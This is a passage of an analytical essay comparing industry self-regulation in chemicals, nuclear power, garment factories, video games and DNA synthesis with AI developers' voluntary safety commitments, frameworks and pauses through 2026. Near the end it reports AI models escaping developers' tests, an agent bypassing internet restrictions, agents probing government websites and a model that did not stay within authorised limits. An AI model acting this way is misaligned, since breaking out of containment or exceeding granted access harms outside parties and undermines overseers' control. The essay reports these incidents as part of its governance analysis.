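Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the difference between accidents and pollution by what each costs the company. An accident injures a company's own workers, stops production and brings lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Managers can prevent some accidents cheaply by paying more attention to safety, and workers have a strong incentive to help. Responsible Care encouraged this by making chief executives sign a report on their company's record and face their peers at regional meetings. Reducing pollution often requires new equipment, and the law did not limit some of the chemicals in the data, so a company that spent money to cut them might get no benefit.

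On this explanation, Responsible Care succeeded mainly where the precautions were already in the company's interest. Its meetings and reports reminded busy executives of precautions they had neglected. That is a benefit, but it is not clearly over-performance, because the companies may have done no more than their own incentives justified. The programme seems to have achieved little where the harm fell mostly on outsiders.

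A similar code for AI developers might therefore work well for precautions such as checking that a test environment has no internet connection, because a break-in by a company's own model is embarrassing and expensive, and the repair can be cheap. The code would probably do much less to stop a developer from releasing profitable model weights that might help criminals attack somebody else.

Companies also differed widely in how seriously they took the chemical code. Nash describes a study of 16 medium-sized members. Some said that Responsible Care had changed little except their paperwork, while others called it a "whole new way of thinking". Almost all had done more to involve employees in local community relations, and all had become stricter with the distributors that stored and transported their chemicals.

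### Codes with a threat behind them

Those distributors wrote a stricter code than the manufacturers had written for themselves. Nash compares how several American trade associations enforced their environmental codes around 2000:

| Code | Who checked members | Strongest sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging Environmental Excellence (textiles) | Members described their own efforts | Little beyond peer pressure |
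| Responsible Care (chemicals) | Members assessed themselves, and could choose outside verification | Disclosure to other members |
| Sustainable Forestry Initiative (timber and paper) | Members could choose outside verification | Expulsion |
| Responsible Distribution Process (chemical distributors) | An outside firm inspected every member on site | Expulsion |

The distributors' association expelled three companies in 1995 for refusing a check of their written policies. It later expelled nine more for refusing on-site inspections. By April 2000, the inspectors had completed more than 120 visits and told only three companies to correct problems and undergo a second inspection.

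The distributors accepted this partly because chemical manufacturers were already inspecting them. Under Responsible Care, manufacturers were supposed to audit their distributors, and each used its own procedure, so a single inspection that all of them would accept saved the distributors trouble. A distributor that refused also risked losing its suppliers. Nash calls this "lead industry regulation" because large companies with valuable reputations impose standards on the firms they deal with.

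This supports the idea that powerful buyers and suppliers can discipline others along a supply chain, but the evidence is incomplete. The association would not name the companies it had expelled, so neighbours and customers could not easily avoid them. The compulsory inspections checked that a distributor had procedures, not whether its workers followed them. A group of 18 manufacturers paid for a tougher check that examined practices such as how workers unloaded trucks, but it was optional. Nash had no data on whether any of this reduced harm.

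The chemical manufacturers strengthened their programme too. From 1996 the association gave a board committee the names of members that were falling behind, and some companies reportedly resigned under this pressure. In 2000 the board decided to rank all 191 members on parts of the code and share the ranking with them. According to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to King and Lenox's findings by saying that the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification.

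King and Lenox's data end in 1996 and those of the two later studies end in 2001, so none can show whether the stricter version worked better. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King reports that the more effective programmes tend to use impartial checks, often by third parties, and to be backed by pressure groups or the threat of government regulation. King and Lenox had already suggested that penalties should come from "informed outsiders", citing the nuclear industry's peer reviews, which were backed by a government regulator.

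### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Chemical pollution adds up across plants, so a programme that persuades half of an industry can still do a lot of good. The danger from synthetic DNA is much closer to a weakest-link problem. Laboratories order custom-made DNA for ordinary medical and agricultural research, but someone planning an attack might try to order DNA sequences from a dangerous organism, and would need only one supplier to send them.

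Several leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed to screen orders and customers. The US government recommended similar checks in 2010 but did not require them. Nearly all the people screening protects will never buy DNA. Screening also costs money and can delay an order, so a supplier that skips it can offer lower prices or faster delivery.

In 2024 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported that 36 of 38 suppliers had filled a test order designed to challenge their screening. The result shows that the weakness extended far beyond one or two careless companies, although a supplier that failed the test might still refuse a real attacker whose identity raised suspicion.

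If the results had been reversed, with 36 suppliers refusing and two filling the order, compliance would have been an impressive 95 per cent, but a determined buyer could still have succeeded by continuing to ask. To prevent that, suppliers that refused an order would have to warn the others or the authorities. Each refusal would then make the next supplier more careful, and the buyer would begin to face several connected checks instead of needing only to find one lax supplier.

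Since the test, the US government has moved away from relying on goodwill. In April 2024 it issued a framework that told federally funded scientists to buy only from suppliers that declared they screened orders. An executive order in May 2025 instructed officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan called for enforcement in place of voluntary declarations, and for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers. Federal funding gives suppliers that sell to universities a strong reason to comply, but much less of a reason to those whose customers are privately funded or abroad.

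### When firms choose whether to join

Researchers disagree about whether voluntary environmental programmes reduce pollution. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) report that some studies find the programmes quite effective, some find no effect and some find that they make matters worse. Vidovic and colleagues put King and Lenox in the last group, which slightly overstates King and Lenox's own conclusion.

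The effects of voluntary programmes are hard to measure, largely because companies choose whether to join, as Jonathan Borck and Cary Coglianese warned in a broad 2009 review. Members that do better than other firms may have been planning to improve anyway, and those that do worse may have joined because they were in trouble. To find out what a programme achieved, researchers have to separate its effect from the companies' reasons for joining, as Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to do.

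Even a programme that greatly improved its members could leave out most of an industry. By 1996 Responsible Care covered 160 of the roughly 1,500 chemical companies that King and Lenox studied. These were mostly large companies. The association's members produced more than half of the industry's output but owned only about a third of its plants.

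## Peer oversight backed by sanctions

In December 1979, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Unlike Responsible Care, INPO achieved full membership. *Learning by Accident* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) reports that every utility running or building a nuclear plant had joined by the end of 1980.

After part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, Walter McCarthy, head of Detroit Edison, told other chief executives that each nuclear licensee was "a hostage of every other licensee". The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first in-depth account of how the industry changed, comes from this remark. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) explains why McCarthy's fear was realistic. Power companies can generate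 electricity in other ways, so one accident could lead a country to close all of its nuclear plants. No country can close all of its banks, so banks have had less reason to police one another.

### How utilities inspect one another

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. In 2010, 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and the system worked like this:

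1. Every two years, a team of about 20 people studies a site's data for two weeks and then spends two weeks there. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other utilities for that inspection only.
2. INPO grades the site from 1, the best, to 5, which means problems serious enough to shut it down.
3. The utility writes a plan to fix each problem. INPO watches the worst sites closely and can arrange help from other plants.
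4. Once a year, INPO's president meets the 26 chief executives in private and reveals every site's grade. Anyone responsible for a 4 has to explain it on the spot.
5. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, looks at the grades and charges the best sites lower premiums.
6. If INPO finds serious problems at a particular plant, it tells the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that can order a shutdown.

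One chief executive called the annual meeting "management by embarrassment". Poor grades stood out because only 10 to 15 per cent of sites received a 3 or 4, while about 40 per cent received a 1, the top grade.

INPO does not publish the grades. At first it sent its inspection reports to the whole industry, but Rees read dozens of them and concluded that the inspectors were holding back criticism because chief executives worried about the reports' possible effects. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and its inspectors became more candid. The drawback of this secrecy is that people who live near a plant can't see how it scored.

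INPO's grades have financial consequences because they are linked to insurance. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would probably lose its cover. None has tried. If losing insurance would cost a utility 500 million dollars, avoiding a 2 per cent chance of losing it is worth spending up to 10 million on INPO's recommendations. A utility that spends this money is no longer over-performing, because the sanction makes the spending in its own financial interest.

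INPO still expects more of plants than the law requires. At a March 2026 NRC conference recorded in the agency's *Shaping a Resilient and Innovative Future for Nuclear Safety* (2026), the NRC's Michael King said that the NRC checks compliance while INPO looks for excellence. INPO had sometimes noticed a plant's performance slipping before the NRC did, even though the plant met every legal requirement.

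### Peach Bottom

The hardest test of INPO's authority came at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant. From December 1984, INPO inspectors reported widespread safety problems there, including employees asleep on the job. A year later they again found serious problems. INPO's president wrote a stern letter to the company's chief executive and met him privately, but inspectors found little improvement on their next visit.

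In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. When Philadelphia Electric submitted a restart plan, a panel of industry experts convened by INPO told the NRC it was seriously flawed. The panel criticised the company's management so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Their successors adopted INPO's reforms, and the plant became safer and more reliable.

INPO had pressed Philadelphia Electric for more than two years without getting the changes it wanted, although people in the industry cite Peach Bottom as proof of INPO's power. Under the NRC's order, the company could not reopen the plant without a credible plan, which gave the panel's criticism much of its force. INPO contributed knowledge that the regulator might not have had, and was willing to use it against a member.

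### Whether INPO made plants safer

Plants' safety records improved. INPO (1999) told a Senate committee that significant safety events per reactor had fallen from 2.38 in 1985 to about 0.1 in 1997 and 0.04 in 1998. According to the NRC's *Fiscal Year 2008 Long-Term Industry Trends Results*, automatic emergency shutdowns (scrams) fell from 0.64 per reactor in 1999 to 0.29 in 2008, though the rate varied a good deal in between.

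David and colleagues examined 5,349 periods of operation at 47 plants. The average period lasted 26 days in 1976–79, 33 days in 1980–85 and 53 days in 1986–91. Longer periods partly reflect better planning, so the researchers separately estimated the risk of an unplanned shutdown, allowing for factors such as the time since a reactor's last refuelling. Most of the fall in risk came after 1985. It was concentrated in the plants that had been worst before Three Mile Island, which are the most important ones to improve when one bad plant can ruin the whole industry. Most of the other plants showed no significant change.

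It is much harder to say how much of this was INPO's doing. Researchers could compare members of Responsible Care with other chemical companies, but every nuclear utility joined INPO, so there were no nonmembers to compare. The NRC also tightened its supervision after 1979. It required more training, increased its inspections and, in the late 1980s, kept several plants closed for years because it considered them unsafe. David and colleagues describe the NRC as leading the overall safety effort.

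Taylor and Wolak add that better operators took over more of the industry, reducing the number of companies running plants from 45 in 1995 to 25 by 2012. Owners also had stronger financial reasons to keep their reactors running. Hausman (2014) found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* that safety improved after about half of American reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to independent producers. However, *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* reports that the effect is much smaller after correcting problems in the data and methods, and that it disappears without the data from 2008 and 2009.

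INPO probably deserves some of the credit, since it trained staff, spread lessons between plants and put pressure on those that lagged behind. But it worked alongside a strong regulator, so the evidence supports the combination of the two, and it is unclear what INPO would have achieved alone.

Peer oversight backed by a regulator can still fail. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking coolant had badly corroded the top of the reactor vessel. GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, called this the most serious safety issue at an American commercial plant since Three Mile Island. The NRC had let the plant postpone the shutdown when it would have checked for the problem. An NRC task force later found that the plant, the industry and the agency had all failed to review relevant operating experience properly. Circulating that experience is one of INPO's main jobs,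 so peer and government oversight had failed in the same way.

The NRC is considering lighter supervision because the industry has performed well for a long time. At the 2026 conference, INPO's head, Robert Willard, welcomed the agency's direction but also said that a strong, independent regulator benefits the industry.

### Two ways to repair a factory

Bangladesh had a weaker state, so much of the pressure on its garment factories came from foreign buyers. In April 2013 the Rana Plaza building collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of them workers who made clothes for Western brands. The brands responded by setting up two inspection schemes, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety and the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety.

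| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Members | More than 200 companies, mostly European, and two global union federations | Almost 30 companies, mostly North American |
| Who ran it | Companies and unions, with equal votes | A board led by the companies |
| Factories covered | About 1,600 | About 700 |
| How to enforce a company's promises | Unions could take it to binding arbitration | The other companies could expel it |
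| Share of identified repairs completed by 2018, by its own count | About 85% | 93% |

Both schemes told factories to repair dangerous wiring, fire exits and structures, and both stopped members from buying from factories that refused. The Alliance alone cut off more than 170 factories. An owner who could normally ignore one demanding customer stood to lose dozens at once.

The repair rates do not show that legally binding promises work better. The Alliance covered fewer factories and had a few very large buyers, such as Walmart and Gap. Several hundred factories also supplied members of both schemes, so the Accord's pressure probably contributed to the Alliance's results.

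The legal difference mattered more when a brand, rather than a factory, broke its commitments. In 2016 the unions started arbitration against two brands, accusing them of failing to make their suppliers carry out repairs on time. Both brands settled, and one agreed to pay more than 2 million dollars, mainly for repairs. Workers and unions had no comparable way to hold Alliance members to their promises.

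Well over a thousand factories did not supply members of the Accord or the Alliance, so neither scheme covered them. They came under a government programme where repairs were far slower. The two schemes could still save many lives, because a factory that fixes its exits protects its own workers even if other factories don't fix theirs. This gap in coverage would be much more serious if one factory's collapse could endanger everyone.

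### Selling violent games to teenagers

In 1993 American senators held hearings on violent video games and threatened to create a federal body to rate them. The industry responded by setting up its own Entertainment Software Rating Board the next year. The board can fine publishers that hide a game's content, and console makers and large shops generally refuse games that have no rating. Shops decide for themselves whether to stop children from buying games rated M, for players aged 17 and over.

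The Federal Trade Commission tested retailers by sending in teenagers aged 13 to 16 without their parents. In 2000, 85 per cent of the teenagers were able to buy an M-rated game. The figure fell to 78 per cent in 2001, 69 per cent in 2003, 42 per cent in the winter of 2005–06, 20 per cent in 2008 and 13 per cent in 2010. For music with a warning about explicit lyrics, the figure was also 85 per cent in 2000, but it was still 47 per cent in 2012.

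The game industry faced a stronger threat of legislation than music sellers did. Several states passed laws in the mid-2000s that would have punished shops for selling violent games to children, but courts blocked them. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's law, partly because of evidence that the voluntary system was working. The rate was still 13 per cent in the next year's test, so compliance did not collapse as soon as the threat receded. Shops had already trained their staff and programmed their tills to prompt staff to check identification, and each refusal lost them only one sale.

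A rate of 13 per cent is a great success if the aim is to reduce children's access to these games. But a determined buyer can try one shop after another, just as a buyer of synthetic DNA can try different suppliers. A teenager who tried five shops, each with an independent 13 per cent chance of selling the game, would succeed about half the time.

### How the threat of law works

*Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) explains why companies regulate themselves when they expect a law. In its model, companies first choose how much pollution to cut voluntarily. The public then decides whether it is worth paying to organise and lobby for legislation.

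Suppose a law would prevent 100 million dollars of harm a year, and a successful campaign for it would cost the equivalent of 30 million a year. If companies voluntarily prevent 71 million of the harm, a campaign would gain only another 29 million, so nobody starts one. The companies have avoided a stricter law, and the public is slightly better off than if it had campaigned. If campaigning cost 10 million, the companies would have to prevent more than 90 million to avoid a campaign. If it cost over 100 million, they could avoid one without preventing any harm.

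Self-regulation is therefore strongest where people could easily get a law passed, and it may stop just short of what that law would require. Maxwell and colleagues found evidence for this in American data on toxic emissions, which fell faster in states where more people belonged to environmental groups.

This example treats an industry as a single company. In practice, firms can free ride on one another's efforts to avoid legislation, so an industry needs sanctions of its own. People may also overestimate what a voluntary scheme is achieving and give up a campaign too soon.

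The oil spill commission describes a case where this seems to have happened. After political opposition blocked regulation of toxic ash from coal-fired power stations, electric utilities offered a voluntary plan and the Environmental Protection Agency stepped back. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. The commission also blames a voluntary programme, started in 2004, that let large investment banks assess their own risks. The head of the Securities and Exchange Commission closed it in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

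### Where frontier AI stands

| | Nuclear power | Bangladesh factories | Video games | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of firms** | 26 utilities in 2010 | Over 200 buyers and 1,600 factories in the Accord | Many publishers, but few console makers and large chains | A handful of leaders, with open-weight developers months behind |
| **Shared fate** | Very strong: one accident could close every plant | Moderate: brands shared the bad publicity but could buy elsewhere | Moderate: a scandal could bring a law for everyone | Uncertain: an accident could hurt all developers or help a rival |
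| **Visibility of breaches** | High to peers, low to the public | High: engineers inspected, and the Accord published its reports | High: anyone can send a teenager into a shop | Low: developers missed intrusions by their own models for months |
| **Sanction** | Higher premiums, loss of insurance, dismissal of managers | Loss of orders, and arbitration against brands | Fines for publishers, and no shelf space for unrated games | No penalty that reaches every developer |
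| **Public backstop** | A regulator that can shut plants | A weak state, but arbitration awards that courts could enforce | A credible threat of law until 2011 | Some state laws and a voluntary federal accord |
| **Rivalry** | Low: mostly regional monopolies | High on price | Moderate: a refused sale costs little | Very high |

AI compares best with nuclear power in the first row, the number of companies. INPO had to organise dozens of utilities, many of which have since merged, while four companies released most of the leading closed models in late 2026. But INPO knew which companies had to be members because utilities need a licence to run a reactor, whereas AI developers can start competing without permission.

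AI developers are also less affected by each other's failures than nuclear utilities are. When models from four developers escaped from Irregular's tests, customers did not abandon the industry. As businesses come to depend on AI, a government's threat to shut all of it down will become less believable, and developers will be in a position more like that of banks than nuclear utilities.

Inspecting an AI company would be harder than inspecting a power station. In *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, Ellis (2015) draws on his time as head of INPO to explain why other industries have struggled to copy INPO. The utilities used almost identical technology and had no secrets to protect from one another. If OpenAI lent engineers to inspect Google, they would see research that Google spends billions on to stay ahead of its rivals. Neutral evaluators such as METR could inspect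 instead, but they would know less about the companies' daily work. Inspections every two years would also be far too infrequent for AI. INPO has found that interval too long for nuclear plants and now monitors them continuously.

Trout proposes a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, which would supply the missing sanction. Like the nuclear insurer, it could base premiums on an inspector's grades and refuse to cover a company that rejected inspection. But two features of the nuclear system would be hard to reproduce without legislation. First, the nuclear mutual covers damage to a utility's own plant, which the utility already wants to avoid, whereas an AI mutual would have to cover harm to outsiders. Second, federal rules require plant owners to carry insurance, and an AI developer that can operate without it would lose little if the mutual expelled it.

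Ball's private certifiers could also pass safety information between competitors, as INPO does. The oil spill commission advised that a similar body for drilling should be independent of the industry's lobbyists. Commission co-chair Bill Reilly wanted that body to be "very strongly backed by a regulatory authority", according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010).

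The biggest difference is that utilities were not racing one another for a prize. Ellis points out that they served separate regions and competed little. Taylor and Wolak add that price regulation limited what an owner could gain by taking risks. The utilities had close to zero "enmity", which in Armstrong and colleagues' race model means how much one team loses if another wins. One company could therefore lend its best engineers to another without losing anything if the other improved. An AI developer that did this might help a rival overtake it.

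In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 AI risks. Competition among developers and states tied for the highest average severity. On average, the experts gave competition a 16.6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if current practices continued (defined by thresholds such as a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of losses). These estimates are opinions about an unusual kind of event rather than measured frequencies, but they suggest that few specialists expect AI companies to cooperate as neighbouring utilities do.

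That could change after an accident. Before Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry was fragmented too, and officials later described each utility as an "island unto itself". But the reactor's containment held, so the utilities had the chance to found INPO and improve. AI developers could count on a similar chance only if their first very serious accident were containable.

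## How AI developers have kept their voluntary commitments

American nuclear utilities founded INPO nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, but AI developers began making joint safety commitments without such an accident. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, gave the White House the same eight commitments on safety, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. There was no penalty for breaking the commitments, and the White House set up no way to check whether companies kept them.

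### The 2023 White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked all 16 companies against the eight commitments. They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company asks outsiders to look for weaknesses in its models and whether it limits which employees can access its model weights. Two researchers separately answered each question using what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. The two agreed 76 per cent of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

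| Questions satisfied | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The 16 companies scored about 53 per cent on average. The six highest scorers were the six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum. They averaged about 74 per cent, while the other ten averaged about 40 per cent. King and Lenox found the opposite in the chemical industry, where companies that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to join Responsible Care. But the Forum's members may have scored higher simply because they had more staff to write about their safety work.

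All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute partly to market forces. Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. (The paper also gives 22.9 per cent, but 17 fits the individual scores.) Eleven companies scored zero, and none met all three criteria. The next lowest average was 34 per cent, for rewarding outsiders who report faults.

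The result for weights is worrying, because a thief can target the company that guards them worst. However, a zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence of protection. A company may have good reasons to keep its defences secret, some of the 16 do little model training of their own, and Meta was already giving its weights away. High scores can also be misleading. Companies averaged 92 per cent on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but half of them met most of this commitment automatically because they made no models that produced either.

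The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed what companies did. A company that would have tested its models anyway gets the same mark as one that started because of its promise. Some companies were also reluctant to renew their promises after Donald Trump won the 2024 election. Reporters asked all 16 whether they would keep the commitments they had made under Joe Biden. Only a handful said publicly that they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

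### The safety frameworks promised at Seoul

The next set of promises was more specific. At an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more signed later. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* explains that each company would state in its framework which risks it considered intolerable and how it would avoid them. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below the limits it had set. The companies had until the next summit, in France in February 2025, to publish the details.

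By March 2025, 11 of the 20 companies had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Of the other nine, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung had a framework covering AI that runs on devices such as phones, and seven had published nothing. Ten of the 11 frameworks came from the original 16 signatories, so at most 10 of those companies met the deadline, and xAI's framework was still a draft. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported soon after the summit that most of the 16 had broken at least part of the promise, including Meta, xAI and the French developer Mistral. The number of published frameworks has since risen to 12, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

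AI developers have published safety frameworks, but these have scored poorly. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent.

A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most companies could improve greatly without inventing new practices. The gap between the typical framework and the best practice was widest on governance, which includes who makes safety decisions and who checks them. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and most scored zero on having an executive responsible for risk.

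Many of the promises are also too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has kept them. Every company scored below 25 per cent on stating how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" without explaining how to measure severity, or use "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development. Responsible Care's requirements were similarly vague.

Stelling and colleagues worked at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how companies manage AI risk. They scored the commitments in companies' frameworks, but a company may do more or less than it has written down. They acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since the industries they used as models have had decades of practice.

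### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies in six areas, using evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. One area is "existential safety", which includes a company's plans for keeping very powerful AI under human control.

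| Company | Overall score and grade | Signed the Seoul commitments | Had published a safety framework | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | Yes | Yes | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | Yes | Yes | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | Yes | Yes | D |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | Yes | Yes | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | Yes | No | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | No | No | F |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | Yes | Yes | F |
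| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | No | No | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | Yes | No | F |

The average score is 1.27, roughly a D+, on a scale where an A is 4. Mistral's score is an eighth of Anthropic's. Mistral's score matters more than the average for a harm that depends on the least careful company.

Z.ai and Mistral still had no safety framework more than a year after the Seoul deadline. Both publish the weights of capable models, so they have more reason than most developers to decide in advance which risks are intolerable.

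The experts also found that none of the nine companies had run trials to measure how much its flagship model helps people cause harm, and that almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its safety tests. Only OpenAI disclosed the timing of outside testing relative to internal use of its models. It said outsiders finished testing only after its staff had used the model widely for some time.

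Like Wang and colleagues, the experts rely mainly on what companies choose to disclose. The index therefore rewards openness, and a secretive company could be safer than its grade suggests. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims or assess how well they protect their model weights. Each expert also decides which evidence matters most, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

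The institute also campaigns on the issues it measures. Of the 37 indicators, one records whether a company answered the institute's own survey, and another records whether the company endorsed a statement on superintelligence that the institute organised. These two indicators favour companies that cooperate with the institute, but they can have only a small effect on the results.

Mistral told the news agency AFP that the index does not suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The objection is partly fair, since a company that gives its models away cannot monitor users as OpenAI can. But Mistral could still publish a safety framework, as it promised in Seoul. xAI, whose leading models are closed, also failed, so openness alone does not explain the low grades.

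### Promises that depend on rivals

The companies with the best grades have also weakened some of their promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had pledged to pause if their models became too dangerous for their safeguards. By mid-2026 all four had weakened or dropped these pledges, according to the index's reviewers. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) suggested that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had replaced it with anything durable.

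Under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. When OpenAI introduced this clause in April 2025, it said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it did not meaningfully increase the chance of severe harm. It also said its safeguards would remain more protective than the competitor's.

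Anthropic's change went further. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped that commitment. Sabina Nong, who led the evidence gathering for the index, said that Anthropic would now consider pausing only if its competitors did the same (Krishan, 2026, *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*). Semafor instead reported that Anthropic would not pause unless it had a significant lead.

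Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones take the lead and set the pace. Gan's model partly supports this, because one lab's restraint achieves much less in it than a binding rule on all three labs. But a lone pause still makes a catastrophe less likely in the model, so it could greatly benefit the public even if it ruined the company that paused.

Conditional promises also have a practical defence. Competitors have little reason to rely on an unconditional promise if the company would break it as soon as keeping it became expensive. A modest promise that the company will keep gives them better information. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Krishan that people inside the companies "feel really trapped in this race", and that only binding standards for everyone can work.

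A commitment to pause if others do helps companies in an assurance problem, but a condition that lets a company lower its safeguards when others lower theirs allows one company's carelessness to spread. One of the index's reviewers saw this second kind of condition in all the developers' frameworks, where "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices".

Suppose four developers each have an independent 95 per cent chance of maintaining their safeguards in a given year. If their promises are unconditional, there will be 0.2 lapses a year on average. If instead one lapse leads the other three to lower their safeguards too, there is an 81 per cent chance that all four maintain them and a 19 per cent chance that none does. The average rises to 0.74 lapses a year, nearly four times as many. This increase matters much more for harms that add up across companies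 than for a catastrophe that needs only one careless company, because the first lapse is enough to cause the catastrophe. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the competitor should limit the damage, but OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met its conditions.

Standards can also weaken without any company clearly breaking a promise. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released. Suppose each company may release a model if it raises existing risk by no more than 10 per cent. After ten releases that each raised it by the full 10 per cent, the risk would be about 2.6 times as high, even though every company had followed its own rule.

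In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that this support was conditional on several well-funded companies, in countries including the United States and China, stopping at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None of the companies offered to pause first or defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

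The companies may have been sincere in setting these conditions, since a company in a stag hunt would want to stop only if the others did. But a company that never intended to stop could make the same statement without sacrificing anything, because nobody expects the conditions to be met soon. A company could show that it is sincere by making a sacrifice, such as giving outside inspectors access to its unreleased models and letting them report what they find.

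The index's panel wants each company to promise to pause regardless of what its competitors do. Keeping such a promise would usually be over-performance.

### The pauses and calls for pacing in 2026

Some developers did pause some of their work in 2026. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says it also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Three days later, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

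OpenAI went further in late September, when it said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked this decision to an agent that bypassed internet restrictions on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that, in internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

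Meanwhile, people in the industry were calling for a slower pace. Staff signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators whether or not other companies did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei and promised to match that commitment. xAI's founder, Elon Musk, also endorsed Amodei's position.

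These events are the best recent evidence that competing developers can hold back. A company could fall behind during a two-week pause like OpenAI's when rivals release new models within days of one another. A company gives up even more by shelving a finished model, because it has already paid to train it.

It is harder to say whether the pauses were over-performance. They all followed incidents in which the companies' own models had gone beyond their limits. A company in that position can expect investigations, worried customers and possibly lawsuits, so pausing to make repairs may be in its own interest. OpenAI also had a commercial reason not to sell a model that might ignore its instructions. The companies may still have done more than self-interest required, but nobody outside them knows what the pauses cost or how much trouble they avoided.

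The pauses were not collective. OpenAI's and Anthropic's probably overlapped in August, but they covered different work, and neither was conditional on the other. Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down. By November, Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing flagship models again, as were Google and Alibaba.

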